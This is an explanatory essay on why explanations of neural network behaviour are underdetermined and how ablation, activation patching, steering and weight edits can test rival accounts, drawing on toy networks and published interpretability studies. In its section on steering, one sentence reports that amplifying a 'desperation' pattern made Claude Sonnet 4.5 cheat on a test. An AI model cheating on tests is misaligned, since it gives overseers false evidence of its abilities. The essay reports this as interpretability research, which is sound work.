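# Why explanations of neural network behaviour are underdetermined, and how editing experiments can test them

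## What counts as explaining a network's behaviour, and what counts as editing it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Because nobody wrote the rules, anyone who wants to know why a network gave a certain answer has to study the trained network. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Philosophers of science have long known that several explanations can fit every observation and still contradict one another, and interpretability researchers face the same problem. One proposed remedy is to change something deliberately, such as a word in the prompt or a number inside the network, and check which explanation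 predicted the result.

### What a network computes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It does arithmetic on those lists in a series of layers, then gives a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the multipliers in this arithmetic. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input, so activations vary with the prompt.

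Most current chatbots use a design known as the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel to which every component adds something. Each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and layer $\ell$ updates that list in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

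Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream, the list of numbers the network keeps for each position. The list at any depth therefore equals the starting list plus everything the components have added so far, so researchers can remove or replace one contribution and run the rest of the computation.

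Anyone with a copy of the weights can print out every one of these numbers for any prompt, and in one sense the printout is an explanation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the full graph of the arithmetic as a causal account of how an input becomes an output. But it adds that the graph is large and hard to interpret directly, which is why researchers look for a smaller graph containing only the parts that matter. The numbers are also unlabelled. Barez and colleagues describe neurons (single units of the network) that respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, so even a short list of the most active neurons may not reveal what the network is tracking. Knowing the training procedure doesn't help much either. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares training to evolution, as a simple procedure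 with intricate products.

The printout lacks compression. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good explanation answers a why-question by exploiting regularities in what people have observed. Somebody therefore has to decide what to leave out, and different decisions lead to rival accounts.

### Prompt, mechanism and training

Suppose a chatbot refuses a request. Someone who asks why could want to know which words in the prompt drove the refusal, what computation inside the network turned those words into a refusal, or what in the training data led the network to compute that way. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents these as versions of one task, in which a method scores input features, model components or training examples by their contribution to an output. The methods do share this form, but an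 answer to one question doesn't answer another. Barez and colleagues point out that methods that score the input identify which words matter but not the computation that links them to the output. Methods that score training data generally don't examine the internal computation at all.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate why this matters. A model's refusal might depend on something like a concept of toxicity, or on superficial correlates of toxicity, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. Either computation would refuse a hateful message about one of those groups, but only the one based on correlates would also refuse a harmless question about the same group. Editing a prompt or a trained network can help explain the role of the prompt and the internal computation. Tracing a computation back to its training data requires other experiments, such as retraining without some of the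 examples, and is a separate subject.

An explanation here is a claim about what causes a network's behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also require a mechanistic explanation to give a causal chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps, and to cover only the network, not the wider system around it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network where it runs. In their example, an explanation of how a vision network recognises rectangles might be that some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component checks that four right angles are present.

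The "where" is usually a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour. Méloux and colleagues require that it contain at least one path from input to output. They also require a mapping, a rule for translating activations into the variables of the algorithm. For instance, a rule might translate a neuron's activation above some threshold as "right angle present". The mapping must be consistent, meaning that running part of the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

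Two explanations are incompatible when they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms or different locations. Explanations at different levels of detail, such as "the network looks for right angles" and a page of arithmetic for one of its neurons, can both be true. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing only explanations that share a goal and a way of simplifying, so that the remaining explanations conflict.

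### Underdetermination

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines underdetermination as several incompatible explanations being equally consistent with all the available evidence, and calls the problem pervasive in interpretability. Philosophers were already using the word for two different problems, which Kyle Stanford separates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. A slightly extended version of his shopping example shows the difference.

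Suppose someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Four combinations fit the receipt: one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three oranges and four apples, or four oranges and two apples. This is contrastive underdetermination, where all the evidence fits rival hypotheses equally well. Suppose a friend then guesses three oranges and four apples, and assumes that an orange weighs 200 grams and an apple 150. The bag should weigh 1.2 kilograms, but the scale reads 1.3. The bag may hold two oranges and six apples, or the guess may be right and the fruit is heavier than the friend assumed or the scale is off. The guess or one of the assumptions must be false, but you can't tell which from the reading alone. Kyle Stanford calls this holist underdetermination, an idea that goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

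The particle theory of light predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, while the wave theory predicted that it would travel slower. Foucault's experiment showed that it travels slower, and many people considered the matter settled. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted a system of propositions as a whole, and that determined physicists could have rebuilt the particle theory to agree with the result. He concluded that no experiment is ever "crucial". W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that one can keep any belief by making enough changes elsewhere.

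Blaming an assumption for a failed prediction is only sometimes right. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, but that explanation failed, and general relativity later accounted for the discrepancy.

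A researcher who edits a network faces the same problem as the astronomers. Suppose an explanation credits one component with producing an answer, but the answer survives when the researcher switches that component off. The explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about the normal case and the hidden assumption that nothing else can do the same job may be wrong. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways. Larry Laudan's reply to Quine, that a logically possible rescue is not necessarily a reasonable one, seems like common sense here. Anyone who saves the explanation by positing a backup component has made a new claim and ought to look for that component.

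The contrastive problem would remain even if every assumption were secure. Duhem observed that refuting one of two hypotheses proves the other only if no third is possible, and physicists cannot guarantee that. Light, for example, might be neither a particle nor a wave. Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well as the ones they held, so any list of rivals is probably incomplete.

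Kyle Stanford's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023) restates the intended challenge of underdetermination: there may be more than one well-confirmed account of the hidden workings behind the phenomena. The claim that a theory holds only when people are looking is not a serious rival, because it is a general scepticism that applies equally to every belief. Many philosophers want to see a serious rival before they lose confidence in a theory. Méloux and colleagues have produced such rival accounts for small networks.

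It also matters whether further evidence could decide between the rival hypotheses. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, so no observation will ever decide between those versions. In the basket example, counting the fruit would settle the question, but weighing it might not. If an orange weighed exactly twice as much as an apple, all four baskets would weigh the same. New evidence helps only where the rival hypotheses predict different results. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that a judgment that no test can separate two hypotheses depends on the instruments and background assumptions of the day, and may not last.

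Two toy networks, P and Q, compute the same function in different ways. Each takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each has two neurons, and a neuron replaces any negative total with zero. In P, the neurons compute *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, so one detects "*a* without *b*" and the other detects "*b* without *a*". The output is their sum. In Q, the neurons compute *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* − 1. The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, so Q counts the ones and corrects the total when both inputs are 1.

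| Inputs (*a*, *b*) | P and Q, unedited | P, second neuron set to 0 | Q, second neuron set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can never tell P from Q, because these four inputs are the only ones possible. Setting one neuron to zero does distinguish them, so whether a tie is permanent depends on the kind of evidence one admits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that a common reason for looking inside networks is that a single task has many possible algorithms. The paper also stresses that behaviour remains indispensable evidence. It does in this toy case too, since the edit distinguishes P from Q by changing an output.

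### Five kinds of edit

A targeted edit, or intervention, is a change to a prompt, activation or weight, made to test or use a claim about what that item does. Artificial networks suit such experiments far better than brains do, because researchers can readily observe and alter a network's internal states. Edits differ in what they change and what they leave alone, which limits what each can show.

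A prompt edit changes the text but not the weights, so every activation that depends on the altered words can change. To test the two accounts of the refusal, a researcher could delete the name of the demographic group from a harmless request and see whether the model still refuses. The result would be evidence about which part of the prompt mattered, but many different internal computations could produce the same result.

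To ablate part of a network, a researcher replaces its activation with zero, as in the toy networks, or with its average over many inputs. The prompt, the weights and everything the network computed before that part stay fixed, while later parts recompute from the new value. If the behaviour suffers, the part was necessary for it under those conditions. Researchers also replace everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient on its own. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

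Activation patching uses two runs. The researcher replaces an activation during one run with the value it took in another, keeping the weights and the first run's prompt fixed, so that only the chosen activation and whatever depends on it can change. The usual measure of the effect on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})$$

where $S$ is the patched part and $M$ is a score such as the gap between the network's preferences for two candidate answers. A related swap comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model links Dallas to Texas and answers "Austin" when the question is about the state's capital. In a review of the study, the blogger ht0324 recounts that replacing the internal features for "Texas" with those for "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento", and finds the experiment convincing. It does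 show that those features can drive the answer. Whether they are what normally drives it is a further question.

Steering adds to a network's activations instead of replacing them. The researcher picks a direction in activation space, called the steering vector, and adds a multiple of it while the network runs, which pushes behaviour towards some trait. The prompt and the weights stay fixed. Stanford's Luo Lab, in *how emotions affect llms*, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers increased the activations that made up a pattern for desperation, and the model began to cheat on a test.

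A weight edit changes some of a model's stored numbers, for example to make it complete a factual sentence differently, while the prompt and the other weights stay fixed. Edits to activations end with the run, but a changed weight stays in place for every later prompt, so a researcher who wants to know what the edit did has to check prompts unrelated to the original claim.

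## How many incompatible explanations fit one network

P and Q are different networks that behave alike until someone edits them. Many explanations can also fit a single network, even when all its weights are known. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidate explanations, and they almost never found exactly one that passed.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

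The first example is a network that computes XOR, as P and Q do. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation of it consists of some logic gates (yes-or-no operations such as AND, OR and NOT) and the neurons that carry each gate's result.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. To imitate this approach, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. A circuit passed if it made no errors. They then went through each passing circuit layer by layer. For every neuron, they looked for a threshold above which activations count as 1 and below which they count as 0, and for a logic gate that would produce those values from the neuron's inputs.

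Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Their test is interchange accuracy, the share of activation swaps after which the network's output matches what the proposed algorithm predicts for the same swap. Suppose the algorithm is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and the inputs are 0 and 1, so the correct output is 1. The researcher takes the neuron that supposedly carries "at least one input is 1" and replaces its activation with the value from a run where both inputs were 0. The same change in the algorithm turns the output to 0, so the network's output should turn to 0 as well. With $N$ possible inputs, the score for one step of the algorithm is

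$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Net}(b \leftarrow s) = \mathrm{Alg}(b \leftarrow s)\big]$$

where $b$ is the input to the edited run, $s$ is the input to the run that supplies the replacement, and the bracket equals 1 when the network and the algorithm agree and 0 otherwise. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are sixteen pairs to check. A mapping is perfect if every step of the algorithm scores 1.

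In this one network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in all. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each algorithm.

Two of these three tests already involve edits. Deleting everything outside a circuit is an ablation, and interchange accuracy uses activation patching. Only the test of the gate readings relies on the activations a circuit produces without intervention. So the surplus of explanations isn't due to a lack of experiments. But the edits are narrow. The ablation doesn't show that the full network needs the circuit, and the patching changes one step of the algorithm at a time, using only values that occur on ordinary inputs. Two explanations can imply the same results for all of these edits but different results for others.

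When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. These figures exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit-first counts are too low because that search skipped the largest circuits to save time.

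Training the networks to a lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places in the network where each algorithm could be located. Several explanations even fitted untrained networks that happened to compute a gate. Training one network on several gates at once helped more. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell with each added gate up to four, and didn't change significantly after that. Presumably a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things with the same weights.

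The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It has two layers of 128 neurons followed by layers of three. Méloux and colleagues searched only the narrow layers and found 3,209 circuits that passed. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, forms a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many. This suggests that the problem persists with realistic data. It is weaker evidence about whether the problem persists in larger networks, because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks.

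### Are the counted explanations really rivals?

Many of the explanations in a count like 45,543 might be the same one under different names. Méloux and colleagues give enough detail about another XOR network to check. That network had 59 passing circuits with 114,230 readings in total, and they list all 24 readings of one circuit.

The 24 readings use only six combinations of split points. Readings with the same combination count the same activations as 1 and differ only in how they label the gates. For example, one neuron is an OR gate in one reading and a copy of its first input in another. These two gates give different outputs only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. The first input comes from a neuron that stands for "not both" and the second from a neuron that stands for "neither". Whenever "neither" is true of the network's inputs, "not both" is true as well, so that case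 never occurs.

The two readings predict different results if a researcher sets both neurons by hand to a combination that can't occur when the network runs normally. The test didn't include that edit. For someone who only watches the network, the readings differ only in their labels.

Readings with different split points differ in more than names. One neuron in the first layer is read as "not both" in twelve of the readings and as "neither" in the other twelve. The split points imply that its activation has three levels: highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron looks like "not both" with a low split point and "neither" with a high one. Both descriptions are accurate, but the activation tracks how many inputs are 1, much like a neuron in Q. The readings conflict because Méloux and colleagues allowed every variable only two values. A reading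 with three values could replace both.

The algorithm-first search also contains duplicates. Méloux and colleagues say they exclude trivial variants such as negated gates, yet two of the four algorithms that fit this network are "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which use the same neurons with every 0 and 1 swapped. Some of the passing circuits may be near-duplicates too, since a circuit that passes the test can pass again with an idle connection added.

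So the raw counts overstate the number of incompatible explanations, perhaps by a lot, but more than one remains. In the same network, an explanation can place the step "at least one input is 1" in either of two first-layer neurons and get a perfect score. The two explanations differ on where the computation happens, so renaming can't reconcile them.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

An obvious way to choose between explanations is to keep the one with the fewest parts. This has some merit. Every part of an explanation is a claim that needs evidence, and preferring sparse circuits removes connections that do nothing and so have no evidence behind them.

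Simplicity is much less useful for choosing between real rivals. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different candidate because it has one more node. The two possible locations for "at least one input is 1" are equally simple, since they involve the same algorithm and the same number of neurons. What counts as simple also depends on the vocabulary. XOR takes several steps with logic gates, while someone who allows counting can describe Q in one sentence.

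The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's answers can also mislead, because if the network has a main route and a backup, the circuit will leave one of them out. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, which seems like a better use of researchers' effort than counting nodes. Under this rule, an explanation can leave out a part only if researchers show that the part makes no causal difference.

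The simplest explanation of one network may not fit another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) trained to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reach 100% accuracy. A group of units counts as carrying the answer if swapping the group's activations works more than 90% of the time. The smallest such group has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

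### Do language models have the same problem?

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can extract several circuits for the same behaviour and see whether they differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this 75 times in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In the copying task they used, the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The researchers drew the tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and extracted the circuits with an automated method that deletes the connections that affect the output least.

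The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency returned different circuits. Despite these differences, the models seem to use the same mechanism to copy rare and common tokens. Connections that the method found with only one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between runs with rare and common tokens also pointed to a single computation.

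Finding no difference is weak evidence if the tests couldn't have detected one. To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. Their procedure detected the difference in those six, but it could still miss very small effects or specialization at particular positions in the text.

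On this evidence, language models share the problem of multiple locations, but the same algorithm may appear in several of them. The search method seems to pick one of many interchangeable routes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which also starts from the finding of Méloux and colleagues, reports by contrast that its own circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the tokens, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied choices of analysis that a researcher could defend. Someone who finds two different circuits therefore has to test whether they do the same thing.

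Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons in three language models with roughly one to two billion weights, using two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, where the correct answer in this example is Simba. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first-step answer to the correct one. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

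Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer from Scar to Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in the correct answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. This split is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

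These subsets seem to be parts of one mechanism rather than rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, with each shifting the output slightly in the same direction, so it takes fewer neurons to change the answer when the model's confidence is low. The result is a problem only for someone who patches one subset, sees the answer change and concludes that those neurons are the only cause.

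### A dispute over group multiplication

Méloux and colleagues searched for rival explanations by computer, while two other teams unintentionally produced rival explanations of the same kind of network.

The network's task is to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and they call the combining multiplication. The network takes two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and gives each of the 120 possible answers $z$ a score:

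$$f(z \mid x, y) = b(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

Each hidden neuron $i$ adds a number for $x$ to a number for $y$. As in P and Q, ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. The weight $u_i(z)$ determines how much the result counts for or against each answer $z$, and $b(z)$ adds a fixed amount to each answer's score. Researchers disagree about how the network works, even though these are its only parts.

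*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained it through representations. A representation assigns each rearrangement $x$ a matrix $\rho(x)$ (a square grid of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In this account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(x)\rho(y)\rho(z^{-1})$, where $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$. The trace is largest when $z$ is the right answer.

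Chughtai and colleagues had substantial evidence. The scores for 120 answers could have varied in many independent ways, but two patterns that the algorithm predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variation. Using only those two patterns reduced the network's loss, the measure of error in training, by 70%. They also reported finding the lookup tables in the weights and the multiplied matrices in the hidden neurons. Ablating the parts that the algorithm needs destroyed performance.

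Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, almost every neuron gave the same value to every rearrangement in a family, such as all those that put a given object in a given place. These families are cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

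A neuron could use cosets to help test whether two rearrangements of five objects, applied in turn, put a certain object in fifth place. The first rearrangement moves the object to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in one of the intermediate places to fifth. The object ends up fifth exactly when those two places are the same. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places for one rearrangement, and the opposite values to the same places for the other, so the total is zero only when the places match. Since ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, a second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output for the mismatches that the first one misses. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and final place, are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

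Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account too. A network that in effect counts how many cosets a candidate answer shares with the right one will produce scores that correlate with the patterns Chughtai and colleagues found. Stander and colleagues could not replicate the rest of the evidence. They said they became confident in their account only after a series of edits had the results they predicted.

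Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then made the same edits to a network that does addition on a 53-hour clock. This network has no useful cosets to work with, because 53 is prime and so the group formed by the clock's hours under addition contains no smaller groups except trivial ones.

| Edit | Accuracy, rearrangements of five objects | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
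|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers for *x* and *y* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every edit has an effect in the same direction in both networks. The most telling edit replaced ReLU with the absolute value. Stander and colleagues had cited the resulting drop in loss as something that their account predicts and the representation account does not, but the loss also dropped in the clock network. Wu and colleagues explain the drop more simply. ReLU of a number $t$ equals $(t + |t|)/2$, and the $t/2$ parts cancel across neurons, so using $|t|$ instead roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. The edits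 could have refuted the coset account, but passing these tests gave it little support, because networks with other algorithms pass them too.

Wu and colleagues also proposed an account that incorporates both earlier ones. In their main example, the matrices of the representation act on five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each matrix only rearranges these points. A neuron's value for an input depends on where that input sends one of the points. Many rearrangements send a point to the same place, which is why Stander and colleagues saw cosets. The values are also combinations of entries from the matrices of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Both teams were right about the individual neurons but overstated how completely they had explained the network. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't worked out how the ReLU neurons could multiply matrices.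 Stander and colleagues hadn't explained why the network uses one set of coset values rather than the many others that would cancel, and had left out the term $b(z)$.

The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. According to Wu and colleagues, the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

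Wu and colleagues checked their explanation by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program takes the real weights and the explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and the largest possible difference between the two networks' scores. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy. Testing the network on every input would give the exact accuracy, so the proof is interesting only if the explanation makes it faster than that.

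For 100 networks trained on the rearrangements, testing every input took 2.20 seconds on average and the proof took 0.75. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. A similar proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for all 100. Judging simplicity by how much computation a proof saves is more defensible than counting nodes, because an explanation gets credit only if what it leaves out provably doesn't matter. But the 0% guarantee doesn't refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues translated it into a proof themselves and acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh.

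Wu and colleagues' own explanation holds for only about half of the networks they examined, although all of them show both of the earlier patterns, the cosets and the single representations. In many of the others, a quantity that should be the same across neurons varies, or some of the required pairs of points are missing. Wu and colleagues found these exceptions by trying and failing to prove the networks' accuracy.

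## The case for judging an explanation by the edits it predicts

A correct prediction is strong evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would have got it wrong. The coset account of group multiplication correctly predicted the effects of a series of edits, but this was weak evidence for it, because a network that can't use cosets responded to the same edits in the same way.

Some rival explanations of a network's behaviour fit the observations equally well. If they name different causes, they predict different results for at least one edit to the network. The result of that edit supports the explanation that predicted it, and the support is stronger the more the rivals' predictions differed from that result.

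### Why rivals that fit the same data disagree about an edit

Looking inside a network doesn't by itself show which of two equally well-fitting explanations is right. A common method is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to read a feature of the input, such as whether a word is a verb, from the network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Likewise, a probe's success is equally consistent with the network using the feature and with the feature merely leaving a trace in the activations.

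The philosopher James Woodward has worked out why edits do better. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, compares two systems of equations that fit exactly the same data. His example is abstract, but two adjoining rooms with a heater each will serve. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the heater settings, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ the rooms' temperatures in degrees above the outdoor temperature. In one explanation, each heater warms its own room and the rooms warm each other:

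$$T_A = H_A + 0.5\,T_B, \qquad T_B = H_B + 0.5\,T_A$$

In the other, each heater warms both rooms directly and the rooms have no effect on each other:

$$T_A = \tfrac{4}{3}H_A + \tfrac{2}{3}H_B, \qquad T_B = \tfrac{2}{3}H_A + \tfrac{4}{3}H_B$$

The second pair is the first pair solved for the temperatures, so any record of heater settings and temperatures fits both equally well. With heater A at 3 and heater B off, both give 4 degrees in room A and 2 in room B. Suppose someone leaves the heaters at these settings and uses a portable stove to hold room A at 10 degrees. Room B will rise to 5 degrees if the rooms warm each other and stay at 2 if they don't.

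Insulating the wall so that room A no longer warms room B would also distinguish the explanations. This changes only one number in the first pair of equations, the 0.5 in front of $T_A$, but all four numbers in the second pair. Woodward expects each number in a correct causal model to represent a separate mechanism that could be altered on its own, and argues that at most one of the models that fit the same data can meet this condition. The condition would greatly reduce underdetermination, but it assumes that the system has parts that can be changed separately. Although a network's weights can be changed separately, the steps of an algorithm that someone reads into the network may not be, for instance if one neuron takes part in two of them.

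Not every way of warming room A is a fair test. If heat from the stove leaks down a corridor into room B, then room B will warm up whichever explanation is right. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, sets four conditions for testing whether X causes Y:

- The intervention alone must account for the change in X.
- The claim under test must imply that this change in X makes a difference to Y.
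- The intervention must not affect Y by any route except through X.
- The intervention must not be correlated with other causes of Y.

He illustrates them with a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Lowering the air pressure to move the needle would also bring a storm, so it wouldn't show whether barometers cause storms. A proper experiment would choose the reading with a random number generator and nail the dial in place. Storms would then come and go regardless of the reading.

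Patching an activation is much like nailing the dial, because the researcher sets the value directly, whatever the earlier layers computed. The researcher also knows from the network's design which later parts receive that value. A prompt edit is more like changing the air pressure, because a new word alters many activations at once. Even patching can violate the condition about other routes if the claim is about a concept and not just a list of numbers, because an activation may carry both "Texas" and "somewhere in America", and replacing it changes both.

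Woodward defines causes by interventions and interventions by causes, which seems circular. He accepts that he can't define causation in non-causal terms this way, but denies that the circularity makes the test useless. To test whether barometers cause storms, one has to know how the nail works and what else causes storms, but one doesn't already have to know whether barometers do. This is close to Duhem's point that a test of one claim takes others for granted.

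On this account, to claim that X causes Y is to claim that some intervention on X would change Y. Two explanations that name different causes therefore disagree about some edit, almost by definition. Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, whereas economists may never be able to run the experiment that separates two models. The difficulty for researchers is finding an edit on which the explanations disagree, among an enormous number of possible edits.

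Woodward requires an explanation to survive some changes to the things it mentions, but not every edit. He gives the example of an equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation fails if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C, but it holds for modest amounts of water and fertiliser, and within that range it explains why one plant is taller than another. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" doesn't meet the requirement. It stays true when the weather changes, but putting a different coin in the pocket won't turn that coin into a dime. A relationship that holds over a wider range of interventions can give a deeper explanation.

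### How much a correct prediction is worth

Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two explanations, and $r$ the result of an edit. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after the edit:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid r)}{P(H_2 \mid r)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was under each explanation. Evidence that fits both equally well has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

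Suppose component A produces an answer according to one explanation, component B produces it according to another, and a researcher ablates A. If A is responsible, the answer should disappear unless the network has a backup for A. If B is responsible, the answer should survive unless the ablation does general damage. Suppose also that the chance of a backup is 50% and the chance of general damage is 10%.

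| Chance of a backup for A | Ratio if the answer disappears | Ratio if the answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

If there is a 50% chance of a backup, the answer vanishing is decent evidence for A, but the answer surviving is only weak evidence against it. If the researcher first searches for a backup and lowers that chance to 10%, both results become more informative. The hidden assumptions that worried Duhem pull the ratio towards 1, which weakens the test but doesn't make it worthless.

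Some evidence has a ratio of about 1 from the start. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that researchers too rarely stated what result would count against their hypotheses. One of their examples was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, such as a cat's ears. When researchers erased a model's training by resetting all its weights to random values, many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps, so those maps can't be evidence of what the network learned.

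The ratio compares only explanations someone has thought of. If nobody has thought of the true one, an edit can still raise the odds of a false explanation over a worse one, so editing experiments don't resolve Kyle Stanford's worry about unconceived rivals.

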